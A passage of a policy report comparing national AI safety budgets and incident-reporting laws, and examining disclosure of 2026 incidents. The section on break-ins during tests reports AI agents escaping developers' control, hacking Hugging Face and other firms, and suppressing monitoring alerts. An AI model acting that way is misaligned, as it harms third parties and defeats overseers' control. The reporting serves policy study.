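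INESIA's was the only one of seven budget lines in the AI strategy's section on trustworthy, energy-efficient and embedded AI for which the government had not fully committed the money. However, the government had announced INESIA only that January, and some of the other schemes had waited a year or more for their first funds.

France's safety share therefore depends on whether one counts planned or committed money. The €36 million was about 3.3% of the €1.1 billion planned for the second AI strategy, but no money had been committed to INESIA by mid-2025. The Cour des comptes also found that the government had used only 35% of the strategy's credits by then, so spending was slow beyond safety too.

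In September 2026, Inria launched a €13.5 million research programme to evaluate the safety and reliability of AI systems, according to LaLIST's *Lancement du programme Évaluation de l'IA* (2026). The programme clearly belongs in the narrow count. France 2030 funds it, but Inria announced it as part of its own role in running national digital research. It is unclear whether the money comes out of INESIA's €36 million. If the two sums are separate, they total €49.5 million, or 1.5% of the €3.3 billion that France 2030 says it has devoted to AI.

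INESIA has had a planned allocation but, on the available evidence, no budget that it controls. Its members have probably done most of the work with their own staff and funds. This has some advantages, since ANSSI already has staff who know how to attack computer networks, but each member can put its other duties first when money is short. The national security secretariat gained 18 posts in the 2026 budget, according to the Sénat, but it has many duties besides AI.

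AMIAD is in a stronger position than INESIA because it has a named line in the defence budget, which deputies have tried to increase by €10 million in an amendment published by the Assemblée nationale. INESIA also lacked a strong advocate at a bad time. In a written question to the government, *Stratégie nationale pour l'intelligence artificielle*, the deputy Antoine Valentin pointed out that the post of national AI coordinator had been empty for eight months, from July 2025 to March 2026.

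### France turns to security

The growth strategy continued in 2026 but brought little identifiable safety funding. In June Lecornu promised another €655 million in AI support for infrastructure, computing power, research, companies and industry. The research could include safety, but he did not mention safety. By October, according to Boero (2026) in *Tous les politiques aiment parler d'IA*, the 2027 budget bill had no article on AI and did not clearly include the €655 million, although the government had created a dedicated AI authority called ARIANE.

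Security arguments were more successful. On 14 October President Emmanuel Macron devoted an entire defence council to AI, which put it on a level with nuclear weapons and space, according to Loupia's *Emmanuel Macron place l'IA au rang du nucléaire et de l'espace* (2026). In November he invited researchers and company leaders to the presidential palace to discuss AI security (Intelligence Online, *Raout élyséen sur la sécurité de l'intelligence artificielle*, 2026). The next month, the government announced a €200 million cybersecurity plan, including €130 million for AI in cyber defence (Le Monde Informatique, *Cybersécurité : 130 M€ fléchés vers l'IA défensive*, 2026).

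That €130 million falls in the middle count and is more than three and a half times INESIA's planned allocation. As in Britain, security concerns led to more money for defences than for research on how models behave. France was slower to impose duties on companies. Loupia notes that the National Assembly had not debated a cybersecurity bill in full session almost two years after the EU's deadline for it.

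INESIA's account of itself has changed too. In 2025, LNE described its work partly as evaluating the reliability and performance of AI systems. In December 2026, ANSSI's *Retour sur la journée scientifique de l'INESIA* described all the work presented at the institute's research day as meant to help the state respond to AI's risks to national security. The tests covered cyberattacks, AI agents, dangerous knowledge of biology and chemistry, and manipulation of public debate. France could make this change without renaming the institute because the French word *sécurité* can mean both safety and security.

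ANSSI, Inria and PEReN also published a technical report on evaluating AI in cybersecurity, so the closer link with national security has not stopped the institute from publishing, unlike in the United States. For 2027, the institute plans better test methods, more work on diagnosing incidents and closer technical cooperation with foreign AI safety institutes.

### Law, growth and the military gap

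The civilian framing has given safety work in Europe some protection, mostly because legislators wrote it into law. American officials stopped the US testing centre's public reports by issuing an instruction, but European governments and the European Parliament had to publicly agree on a new law with fixed dates to delay the rules for high-risk AI systems. Companies that lobbied for simpler rules got more time but did not get rid of the rules.

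Safety work that depends on funding has been less secure than work backed by law. France described INESIA as essential to trust but left it without committed funds for at least its first five months, while paying for chips and embedded software. This fits the argument that economic framing keeps safety spending small relative to industrial support. Slow administration explains part of the delay, since the whole strategy was behind schedule, but a government that saw testing as urgent could have chosen someone to manage the money sooner.

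Because the common rules exclude military AI, each country decides how to test the systems that could do the most harm. AI CERTs claims that European Defence Fund contracts rarely require risk assessments like those in the AI Act. The company sells AI training and does not show how many contracts it checked, so the claim needs better evidence. The European Defence Agency published a white paper on trustworthy AI in May 2025, but defence ministries can ignore its advice.

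The French government is moving military AI further from ordinary oversight. The armed forces minister, Catherine Vautrin, designated defence AI an essential security interest of the nation, according to AASSDN's *L'IA de défense désignée comme intérêt essentiel de sécurité*. The wording matters because the EU treaties let a country withhold information, and set aside some market rules for military equipment, to protect the "essential interests of its security". An amendment published by the Assemblée nationale would have the defence ministry pay for a place to test AI command tools in realistic conditions before troops use them. This would be useful, but even if deputies adopt it, the AI Act would not oblige the ministry to meet a common standard or share the test results with anyone outside.

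## Canada, India, Japan and South Korea: strategies centred on growth

The French government described its testing institute as a way to build trust in AI and so speed up its adoption. The main AI plans of Canada, India, Japan and South Korea are mostly about investment, industry and jobs, so these countries offer a wider test of whether growth is a strong enough reason for governments to pay for safety work.

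### Two packages from 2024

Canada's prime minister, Justin Trudeau, announced C$2.4 billion for AI in April 2024 to "maintain Canada's competitive edge, and secure good paying jobs". According to the law firm Goodmans' *Canada Looking to Maintain "Competitive Edge" in AI with $2.4 Billion Commitment*, C$2 billion was for computing, C$200 million for start-ups and adoption, C$100 million for small businesses and C$50 million for workers whose jobs AI might affect. The remaining C$50 million, or 2.1% of the package, was for a new safety institute.

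The ratio is fair because the two main sums both cover five years. McCarthy Tétrault's *Federal Budget 2024* lists the computing money over that period, and the Government of Canada's *Question Period Note*, a briefing for ministers, lists the institute's money over the same number of years. The average is C$400 million a year for computing and C$10 million a year for the institute.

Ministers gave quite different reasons for the institute than for the package. When they opened the institute that November, they named disinformation, cyber breaches and election interference as risks, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada launches Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2024). The briefing note adds biological weapons and the need to align AI systems with human objectives. Although the institute's purpose was protective, nearly all the money in the package went to economic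 measures.

Canada has since put more money into computing. The federal budget of November 2025 included C$925.6 million over five years for public AI infrastructure, although the government had already set aside C$800 million of that. The C$50 million was only an "initial investment", so the 2.1% applies to the 2024 package, not to Canada's AI spending today. The bill that would have regulated high-impact AI systems died in January 2025, when Trudeau suspended Parliament.

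India's cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission in March 2024, with ₹10,371.92 crore over five years. A crore is ten million, so this is about ₹104 billion. In a reply recorded by the Rajya Sabha (2024), the upper house of parliament, the government said the mission would "position India as a global leader in artificial intelligence" and gave the full breakdown:

| Part of the mission | ₹ crore | Share |
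|---|---|---|
| Computing | 4,563.36 | 44.0% |
| Innovation centre | 1,971.37 | 19.0% |
| Finance for start-ups | 1,942.50 | 18.7% |
| Skills | 882.94 | 8.5% |
| Applications | 689.05 | 6.6% |
| Datasets | 199.55 | 1.9% |
| Overheads and contingency | 102.69 | 1.0% |
| Safe and trusted AI | 20.46 | 0.2% |

India set aside five times as much for overheads and contingency as for safety. Even the 0.2% for safety overstates spending on research into how models fail. TelecomTalk's *Cabinet Approves IndiaAI Mission With an Outlay of Rs 10,371.92 Crore Budget* explains that the money also covers self-assessment checklists and governance guidelines, which are useful but are not research of this kind. Self-reliance was part of the mission's appeal. The official announcement, PMIndia's *Cabinet approves ambitious IndiaAI mission to strengthen the AI innovation ecosystem*, promotes "indigenous" safety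 tools alongside "indigenous" AI models.

The mission started slowly. The government budgeted ₹552 crore for 2024–25 and later cut the estimate to ₹173 crore, according to Outlook Business' *IndiaAI Mission Sees Rs 2,000 Crore Allocation in Union Budget*. Safety's planned share of the smaller sum would have been about ₹3.4 million, or roughly $40,000. The government allocated ₹2,000 crore to the mission for the following year, but a larger budget does not by itself change safety's share. In January 2025 the government also announced an AI safety institute under the mission's safety heading. The institute is a network of universities and research bodies, so it can draw on staff whom others already pay.

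### Japan enlarges its institute

Japan's parliament passed an AI promotion law in May 2025 that requires the government to write a national AI plan but sets no fines for companies. In slides titled *日本の最新の科学技術政策* (2025), Minoru Kiuchi, then the science minister, listed national security among AI's benefits and argued that Japan had to deal with the risks partly to make its AI industry more competitive.

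Japan's government adopted its first Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan in December 2025 and replaced it seven months later. *Japan's Second Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (Cabinet Office, 2026) presents AI as an answer to a shrinking population, weak domestic investment and stagnant wages. The goal is for Japan to become "the most AI-friendly country in the world".

Japan's AI Safety Institute, founded in February 2024, did little testing at first. In April 2026, officials described its weaknesses in the Cabinet Office's draft plan for strengthening it, *AISI機能強化の方向性（案）* (2026). The institute had 31 staff, some of whom also had jobs elsewhere. It could not build its own test tools or evaluate models itself, and it had not looked for hidden backdoors or deliberate malfunctions. It mostly wrote safety guides for companies. The officials blamed these weaknesses on a lack of people and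 money.

The institute's funding had already begun to grow. It received ¥380 million from the supplementary budget for fiscal 2024, which is extra spending that parliament approves partway through the year. The fiscal 2025 supplementary budget set aside ¥8.8 billion to strengthen it, 23 times as much. *経済対策におけるＡＩ施策について（令和７年度 補正予算）*, from Japan's Cabinet Office, puts all AI spending in these budgets at ¥165.3 billion and ¥438.0 billion, so the institute's share rose from 0.2% to 2.0%. These shares are approximate because the totals leave out projects whose AI portion officials could not separate.

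The new money, roughly $55 million, is more than five times the $10 million a year that Congress allows the American testing centre. It pays for test methods, computing equipment and research on robots that work beside people. The Cabinet Office plans to have 60 staff in fiscal 2026 and 100 by fiscal 2028. Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi wants 200, to match Britain.

Japanese officials justified expanding the country's AI Safety Institute (AISI) mainly on economic grounds. In *AIセーフティ・インスティテュート（AISI）の抜本的機能強化の推進* (2026), the industry ministry, METI, says new guides, tools and benchmarks are meant to raise private investment in AI. It reasons that companies will hesitate to use AI agents if nobody can work out what went wrong after an incident. Adoption in Japan was low. Surveys cited in Saitō's *AISIへの期待* (2026) found that 27% of people in Japan had used generative AI in 2024, compared with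 70% in the United States and 81% in China.

Japan is therefore good evidence that an economic framing can bring in safety funding, at least where officials think that a lack of trust is holding back growth. But growth was not the only argument, as Prime Minister Takaichi told ministers in December 2025 that AI directly affected both industrial competitiveness and national security. Her cabinet had approved the ¥8.8 billion as part of an economic package the month before, so her instruction to ministers cannot have caused it, and neither can Anthropic's Mythos model, which appeared in April 2026.

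Security became more prominent in 2026. Japan Herald's *Japan to enhance global cooperation on AI risks* reports that the government revised its plan with AI-enabled cyberattacks and Mythos in mind. The second plan tells the institute, which has kept "safety" in its name, to evaluate advanced models in order to deter "events that threaten national security". The Cabinet Office wanted other ministries to lend the institute 13 officials, including three to work on security and five to work on safety guidelines, data quality and certification for fields such as health care and robotics.

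### A small share of a large budget

The Japanese Cabinet Office's *令和8年度ＡＩ関連予算について* puts AI spending in the ordinary budget for fiscal 2026 at ¥502.7 billion, of which only ¥1.1 billion, or 0.2%, is for AI governance. One industrial project makes up most of that total and lowers governance's share. *Japan launches US$6.2 billion AI initiative* (Chen, 2026) reports that the government committed up to ¥1 trillion over five years to a Japanese AI model for robots and factories, in a project led by the technology investor SoftBank, with ¥387.3 billion falling in fiscal 2026. Without that project, governance would make up about 1% of AI spending.

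About ¥0.8 billion of the governance money is for research on making generative AI more transparent and reliable, which clearly belongs in the narrow count. The education ministry had asked for ¥2.8 billion, according to the budget request, also titled *令和８年度ＡＩ関連予算について*. This may not have been a real cut, because the supplementary budget included money for the same research, so the two budgets should be read together. They total ¥940.7 billion, of which the institute's ¥8.8 billion is 0.9%.

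Japan is also spending on defences against misuse. In November 2026 the government announced a $63 million cybersecurity package that includes a team that will use AI to look for vulnerabilities, according to *Japan Unveils Cybersecurity Package to Combat AI-Assisted Attacks* (Ofonagoro, 2026). The package belongs in the middle count and is slightly larger than the institute's ¥8.8 billion. Japan has thus made a similar choice to Britain and France, but on a smaller scale.

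The institute's future funding is less secure than the staff targets suggest. Its growth has come from supplementary budgets, and Jiji Press' *Economy Ministry to Seek 7.7 T. Yen in FY 2027 Budget* (2026) reports that Takaichi wants to stop relying on them. This could help the institute if ministers give it a permanent budget line, as members of the ruling party have asked. The Japanese Cabinet Office's *令和９年度 予算概算要求の概要* (2026) requests ¥100.9 billion for AI in particular industries in fiscal 2027, including an unspecified amount for safety and risk assessment of advanced models. Meanwhile, the government has become more ambitious about AI, and in November it was preparing to declare that Japan would aim to become the leading AI nation after the United States and China, according to the headline of *Japan to Declare Aim to Become AI Nation after U.S., China* (2026).

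### South Korea: duties without a clear price

South Korea relies more on law than the other three. Its AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, is meant to protect people's rights and strengthen national competitiveness. It supports research, data centres and start-ups. Companies that offer "high-impact" AI, in areas such as health care and hiring, must manage the risks and provide human oversight. Developers of the largest models must assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life. The maximum fine is 30 million won (roughly $20,000), and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

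These duties make companies pay for some safety work, but none of the three counts includes private spending. A government could therefore have a low safety share because it requires companies to do the testing. However, the fines are so small that a large developer might decide it is cheaper to ignore the rules.

The Act also gives South Korea's AI safety institute a legal basis. The institute opened in November 2024 in Pangyo, a technology district south of Seoul, and 24 companies, universities and research bodies agreed to work with it, according to Asia Business Daily's *Global Solidarity and Public-Private Cooperation Hub*. In its April 2026 plan, Japan's Cabinet Office groups South Korea with Canada and Singapore as countries that rely on open-source tools and research communities, and contrasts them with Britain and the United States, which are building up test teams inside government.

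President Lee Jae-myung's government proposed 10.1 trillion won for AI in the 2026 budget, about three times the 2025 figure, as part of a plan to make South Korea one of the world's top three AI powers. The total does not show how much would go to the country's AI Safety Institute, which is part of the state-run Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute. A 2% share would be about 200 billion won, or well over $100 million. That would be a very large sum for such a young institute, so its actual share is probably much lower.

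### The shares side by side

The best measure for comparing the four countries is the share of each one's stated AI funding that is set aside for a safety institute or its nearest equivalent. This is close to the narrow count of safety spending, but it includes some guidance work and leaves out safety research in universities.

| Country | Budget and date | AI total | Safety money | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
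| Canada | Five-year package, April 2024 | C$2,400m | C$50m | 2.1% |
| India | Five-year mission, March 2024 | ₹10,372 crore | ₹20 crore | 0.2% |
| Japan | Supplementary budget, fiscal 2024 | ¥165.3bn | ¥0.38bn | 0.2% |
| Japan | Supplementary budget, fiscal 2025 | ¥438.0bn | ¥8.8bn | 2.0% |
| Japan | The same, plus ordinary budget for fiscal 2026 | ¥940.7bn | ¥8.8bn | 0.9% |
| South Korea | Proposed budget for 2026 | 10.1tn won | No separate figure | – |

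Safety's known shares of spending are all close to 2% or below, which fits the prediction that economic framing keeps safety spending small. But the share can be higher in an economic plan. The British institute's £240 million was 12% of a plan that was also about growth, and ministers there had argued for two years that advanced AI could be dangerous.

Percentages can also mislead, because testing an advanced model costs about as much in Delhi as in Ottawa. Canada's five-year safety funding is worth about $36 million and India's a little over $2 million. If India had spent half as much on computing, its safety share would have risen to about 0.25% without funding any more tests.

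### Military AI in the four countries

Japan includes some military projects in its AI spending total. The fiscal 2026 total includes ¥6.8 billion for research on unmanned combat vehicles, ¥3.8 billion for faster military decision-making and ¥0.2 billion for an off-road vehicle that works with drones. Together, these cost almost ten times as much as AI governance in the same budget. For fiscal 2025, the Cabinet Office listed ¥10.0 billion for an autonomous drone to support combat aircraft, compared with ¥0.8 billion for research on transparent generative AI.

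Some of this military money pays for testing. The drone project was a prototype for studying how well such an aircraft performs and how useful it would be in operations, so part of its cost belongs in the broad count. In June 2025, the defence ministry also issued guidelines for reviewing AI in new equipment, with closer checks on riskier systems. The ministry and the National Security Secretariat both have seats on the safety institute's governing council, according to the Japan AI Safety Institute (2026). This lets military officials learn from civilian tests, but it does not give the institute control over weapons.

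The other three governments keep military AI further from their civilian plans. South Korea's AI Basic Act exempts systems used only for defence or national security, much as the EU's AI Act does.

Canada's defence department published its own AI strategy in 2024 and made ethics, safety and trust one of its five areas of work. In October 2024, India's armed forces adopted a framework for evaluating trustworthy AI, covering reliability, safety and transparency. India's defence ministry had earlier set aside ₹100 crore a year for its AI project agency. That annual sum is nearly five times what the civilian mission provides for safe and trusted AI over five years. All three militaries have accepted that AI needs checking, but neither the strategies nor the Korean exemption gives a cost for the checks.

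### Why the shares differ

National wealth explains part of the gap. India is by far the poorest of the four per person, and its government could reasonably decide that computers and training were more urgent than a testing laboratory. But wealth cannot explain why Japan gave its institute the same 0.2% share as India in one supplementary budget and ten times that share in the next.

The size of a country's AI industry explains its safety share less well. Private AI investment in 2024 was $2.89 billion in Canada, $1.33 billion in South Korea, $1.16 billion in India and $0.93 billion in Japan, according to Saitō. Japan and India had similar investment but now have very different safety shares, while Canada had about three times as much investment as Japan and a safety share close to that of Japan's latest supplementary budget. Domestic developers could also either raise or lower safety spending,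 since they may want an official body to certify their products or may lobby against tests.

Alliances and foreign examples seem to matter more. Canada, Japan and South Korea are American allies and belong to the international network of AI safety institutes, but India was not among the ten members that Japan's AI Safety Institute listed in July 2026. Joint tests require institutes to have staff who can run them. Japan's ruling party named the British institute as the benchmark for Japan's, and Cabinet Office officials compared the two institutes' budgets and staff when they argued for expanding the Japanese one. In 2025 Japan's institute also signed an agreement with Anthropic to share evaluation methods. A country that uses mostly foreign models has good reason to seek such agreements, because it cannot order an American company to hand over a model before release.

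These four cases cannot show that economic framing causes low safety spending, because all four governments use it, leaving none for comparison. A comparison would be hard to find, because few of the national strategies that Faveri and Bhasin read lack an economic framing. The sample also leaves out governments that have a growth strategy but never set up a safety institute, so these shares are probably higher than a wider sample would give.

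Japan's change over time is more informative than the differences among the four countries, but several things changed there at once. Between the two supplementary budgets, parliament passed the AI law, Takaichi became prime minister and foreign institutes moved further ahead. Officials were already making the economic case for safety when the institute had only ¥380 million, so the economic case alone cannot explain why the money came when it did.

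## What governments and the public were told about AI incidents in 2026

The incidents of 2026 are a better test than the four growth strategies of whether a security framing reduces openness, because a few American companies had to explain themselves to several governments within months.

Keeping a fact secret can protect the public if the fact would help an attacker and defenders can manage without it. If the fact would be little use to an attacker, secrecy mostly protects the people responsible from scrutiny.

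### Who has to report an incident

The EU, California and China already require companies to report some incidents, and New York's law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Congress has not passed an equivalent federal law.

| Law | Who reports | To whom | Deadline | What officials publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, most powerful models | Developer | AI Office, sometimes national authorities | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under a voluntary code | No duty to publish |
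| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Supplier of the system | National regulators | 2 to 15 days | No duty to publish |
| California, SB 53 | Developers of models trained with over 10²⁶ operations | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Anonymised yearly summary from 2027 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Large AI developers | New office in the financial regulator | 72 hours | Yearly report |
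| China, cyber-incident rules | Operators of computer networks | Cyberspace, police or sector authorities | 1 to 4 hours | No duty to publish |

These laws inform officials, and none requires a company to warn the public promptly. California even exempts the reports from its public records law.

How the law defines an incident matters more than how quickly developers must report it. Under SB 53, loss of control over a model is a "critical safety incident" only if it kills or injures someone. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls can also count, but only if the deception makes a catastrophe materially more likely and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. A developer could therefore have no duty to report that its AI agents broke into a company's servers.

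The AI Act has a different gap, because it does not apply to research and testing before a model's release. However, the European Commission's guidelines apply the duties on the most powerful models throughout a model's life, including training. A company whose unreleased model escaped from a test could argue that it had nothing to report, and the AI Office could disagree.

China's deadlines are the shortest because its rules cover cyber incidents in general. If AI agents broke into a Chinese hospital's network, the hospital would have to report the damage within hours, but these rules would not require the developer to explain why the agents did it. India has similar rules, with a six-hour deadline for reporting cyber incidents, including attacks on AI systems. South Korea requires developers of the largest models to monitor safety incidents and report on their risk management to the science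 ministry. Britain, Canada and Japan have no general duty to report AI incidents.

Military systems mostly fall outside these laws. The AI Act exempts them, and China leaves the security of military networks to the Central Military Commission. California has no blanket exemption, but its definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity by the federal government. To protect national security, companies can also black out parts of the safety documents they publish under SB 53.

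### The break-ins during tests

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, for about two and a half days. OpenAI announced the incident on 21 July, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). By its own account, OpenAI did not know it had lost control of the agents until days later, when Hugging Face told it about the attack. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI had ignored or missed warning signs for weeks.

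If that is right, OpenAI could not have warned anyone sooner, because it did not know. Most reporting laws are also weak here, because the deadline usually runs from when a company learns of an incident, which gives a company that monitors its models badly more time.

Hugging Face found that the agents had accessed five customer datasets but no other customer-facing models or applications, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, published an independent investigation of the incident in August. On 26 August OpenAI acknowledged in its own report that the agents had also compromised parts of its research infrastructure.

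Three other companies then disclosed break-ins by their own models. Anthropic disclosed four between 30 July and 9 September, and in its September assessment it judged the models' behaviour misaligned but found no attempt at concealment. British government testers reported a separate incident with a Claude model. Meta confirmed in August that one of its models had entered another company's systems, as CNN reported in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*. Google made its disclosure in September, according to The Indian Express' *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI*. OpenAI's announcement may have prompted the others to search their own test records, or made it riskier for them to stay silent.

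In response, Donald Trump relied mainly on the voluntary accord of September. The US testing centre could not publish its own findings because officials had stopped its public reports in June. Britain increased funding for testing but imposed no new duty on the companies to explain what had happened.

The EU's response is the hardest to follow. On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to fine developers of the most powerful models, and it can also demand documents from them. But the AI Act does not require the AI Office to reveal whether a company has filed an incident report. If the Commission says nothing publicly, it may have held a confidential inquiry or no inquiry at all.

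California produced the most revealing public figures about AI incidents. Attorney General Rob Bonta announced an investigation in September, subpoenaed OpenAI on 30 September and sued the company on 16 November. According to Xinhua's account of the complaint, OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of agents during testing in more than 80 incidents, but had publicly disclosed only 27. The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026) also reports Bonta's figure of 80 known incidents.

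California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI under consumer protection and public nuisance laws, neither of which requires proof that anyone was injured. His office argued in *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) that the public should not have to pay to protect itself from OpenAI's "unsafe experiments". The consumer law allows penalties of $2,500 per violation for each defendant. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the two OpenAI entities would owe $400,000 in total, a trivial sum for a company of OpenAI's size. A court could count violations differently, and Bonta also wants it to order OpenAI to change how it works and give up profits.

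OpenAI replied that every major AI lab had identified the same problem, and that it had been transparent about its own. The company has published a good deal. For instance, it reported in early October that agents it used internally could suppress monitoring alerts, and Bonta then cited that report in his lawsuit. Companies may conclude that disclosing problems puts them at legal risk, particularly if the law does not punish them for staying silent.

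OpenAI seems to have left the incidents undisclosed more to avoid scrutiny than to prevent misuse. It could have published the date of each incident and a sentence about who was affected without helping attackers much. But the count comes from the company's opponent in a lawsuit, and some of the undisclosed incidents may have been trivial. Security framing probably had little to do with the lack of disclosure, because companies have commercial reasons to play down their mistakes however a government describes AI.

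### The cryptography warning

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. Much of it depends on mathematical problems with no known fast solution, so a faster method could put many systems at risk at once.

In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that both companies, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government first and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They withheld their methods and the names of the affected algorithms.

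Officials had known for months that something like this was possible. According to *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026), private talks between the companies and the Trump administration began in the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISI that their models were making unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption. The administration asked them to pause this work, partly because intelligence officials feared that China could steal it. It is unclear whether all the companies paused it.

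The public heard nothing until 2 December, when the NSA and two other US agencies revealed that AI companies had made discoveries affecting some encryption in use. The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat", but the NSA separately urged operators of the most sensitive government networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers. Paoletto reported in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* that eight companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, supported the move that day. Edoardo Persichetti, a cryptography researcher, told her that such a warning from the NSA was "quite rare".

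The messages from the NSA and the rest of the government are compatible, although *Confused by warnings?* (Kobie, 2026) suggests that the two disagreed about the danger. Replacing the encryption in a large network can take years, so operators need to start long before an attack is likely. The messages still caused confusion, and *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) reported that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption.

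Allies did not all receive the same information. The United States told Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) about the discovery through classified channels, Martin (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*. Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, confirmed on 3 December that the discovery was new and valid but would not name the algorithms. EU countries worried that the United States was not telling them everything, according to a Politico report relayed by the Azerbaijani news site Zerkalo.

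### Why secrecy can help here

Researchers who find an ordinary software flaw often tell the supplier privately and give it about 90 days to produce a fix before they publish. No single supplier can fix a weakness in the mathematics, because banks, phone makers and websites all have to replace the affected method. An attacker who knew how to exploit the weakness could target whoever was slowest to replace it.

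Defenders do not need to know how the attack works. The post-quantum standards rely on different mathematics, so a network operator can adopt them after only a general warning. Withholding the method therefore protects the public with few drawbacks, and publishing it in December would have been reckless.

The case for secrecy is weaker for other facts that the companies and the government have withheld:

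| Withheld fact | How it could help an attacker | What outsiders cannot judge without it |
|---|---|---|
| The method | It could make an attack possible | Whether the finding is correct and how serious it is |
| The algorithms' names | They show where to look | Which systems to replace first |
| The discovery dates | They might hint at which models to steal | Whether the warning came quickly enough |
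| The models the NSA held back | They show which company to target | Whether the NSA acted fairly and for good reasons |

Part of the secret about the algorithms may already be known. The NSA published guidance telling operators to remove several encryption methods, including some in wide use on websites (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a respected encryption library, used this guidance to infer a likely candidate (Soghoian, 2026, *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*). If he is right, a capable intelligence service could have worked it out too, while a small company without expert contacts still wouldn't know what to replace first.

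Soghoian, who writes about privacy and security, explains that outside checking is difficult because the experts who know the details are, as he understands it, sworn to secrecy and risk losing access to information if they speak. Late on 3 December, NIST, which sets the civilian encryption standards, published one short statement that named no algorithms and did not seem to address the private discoveries. Soghoian worries that organisations will panic and rush upgrades that knock important systems offline.

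The secrecy also leaves organisations with conflicting timetables. Anthropic and OpenAI brought forward their switch to the first half of 2027, while the NCSC kept its deadline of the end of 2030 for the highest-priority British systems. The difference may be justified, since AI companies are obvious targets and can probably change their software faster than a hospital or a power company. But a bank deciding which date to follow has to trust one of them without being able to check the reasons for it.

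### How long officials waited

Withholding the discovery dates is harder to defend than withholding the method. The government waited more than five months to warn the public if the companies found the weaknesses at the start of the summer, but only days if they found them at the end of November. Trump signed an order in June to speed up the move to post-quantum encryption, but outsiders cannot tell whether officials already had AI in mind.

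The government needed time to check the findings and prepare guidance, which could justify a delay of some months. VandeHei reports that the NSA issued its warning faster than even the companies expected. Still, the companies could have made the timing easier to check by publishing a digital fingerprint of each finding as they made it. A fingerprint reveals nothing about a document's contents, but anyone who later saw the document could confirm that it matched.

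Soghoian also asks whether the NSA already knew about the weaknesses and kept quiet to exploit them. There is no evidence that it did. Whitehouse's description of the discovery as new is slight evidence that the NSA didn't know, although it may not share all its code-breaking secrets with Britain. The US government has a formal process for deciding whether to disclose security flaws it finds. Soghoian argues that this process favours secrecy and probably does not cover attacks on the mathematics of encryption.

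Chinese law has a similar effect. Since 2021, it has required companies to report flaws in their network products to the industry ministry within two days, and it generally bars anyone from publishing a flaw before a fix is available. In both countries the government can learn of a flaw well before the public does, although Anthropic and OpenAI seem to have reported theirs voluntarily.

### Secret reviews of new models

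According to VandeHei, the NSA reviews unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew, and the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them. He compares this to a secret regulatory regime and says it is "not entirely clear" why officials keep it hidden.

If VandeHei's account is right, security officials have restrained American companies despite the administration's talk of dominance. That would support the argument that security institutions can strengthen safety work, and would fit the prediction that these institutions will share information with each other and close allies while telling the public little. But his report does not name its sources, and he considers the government's approach smart and proactive, so his account may reflect the views of officials who are proud of that approach.

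The government has good reason to hide a rejected model's most dangerous abilities, and perhaps its name, but less reason to hide how many models it has reviewed and rejected or what standard it applied. Without those facts, Congress and the public cannot tell whether the NSA is too lenient, too strict or biased toward companies that please the White House.

The break-ins and the encryption weaknesses both involved OpenAI and Anthropic, and both came from tests of what their models could do to computer systems. Yet the public learned much more about the break-ins, partly because a working attack on encryption is far more dangerous to publish than a description of an escaped agent. The rest of the difference is probably due to who handled each case. California used consumer law, so its main allegations went into a public court filing. The NSA treated the encryption findings as a national security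 matter, and even harmless details such as dates stayed secret.

### What armed forces disclose

The reporting laws largely exclude military AI, so defence ministries mostly choose what to reveal about its failures. They are more open about aircraft accidents. In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado jet and killed both crew members after its computer classified the jet as an enemy missile. The British defence ministry published a summary of its inquiry in 2004, and the Pentagon's Defense Science Board published a summary on the Patriot's performance in 2005.

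Britain has also published inquiries into crashes of its Army's Watchkeeper drone. In an October 2014 crash, the drone's software registered a landing while the aircraft was still in the air. Neither the Patriot nor the Watchkeeper used the kind of AI that armed forces are buying now, but both cases show that a ministry can explain an automated system's failure while withholding the details an enemy could use.

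Mistakes by AI models that sort intelligence reports or suggest targets leave no physical wreckage, and ministries do not routinely publish them. Some of the best-known error rates came from the press. Bloomberg reported in February 2024 that American soldiers could correctly identify a tank 84% of the time, compared with about 60% for Maven, the Pentagon's system for finding targets in images. In snow, Maven's rate could drop to around 30%.

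A ministry can reasonably keep the snow figure secret, since an enemy who knew it could move its tanks in bad weather. The same argument does not justify hiding how often AI contributed to strikes that killed civilians. An enemy would learn very little from a published yearly total, but legislators could use it to see whether the problem was getting worse. Armed forces usually withhold both, so outsiders cannot easily tell how much of the secrecy prevents misuse and how much avoids scrutiny.

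American legislators have a little more access to information. A law passed in December 2024 requires the defence secretary to send congressional defence committees a yearly report, through 2029, on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. These reports could show which weapons skipped a review, but they mainly cover what the department approved rather than what went wrong afterwards.

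## Summits, weapons talks and US–China dialogue

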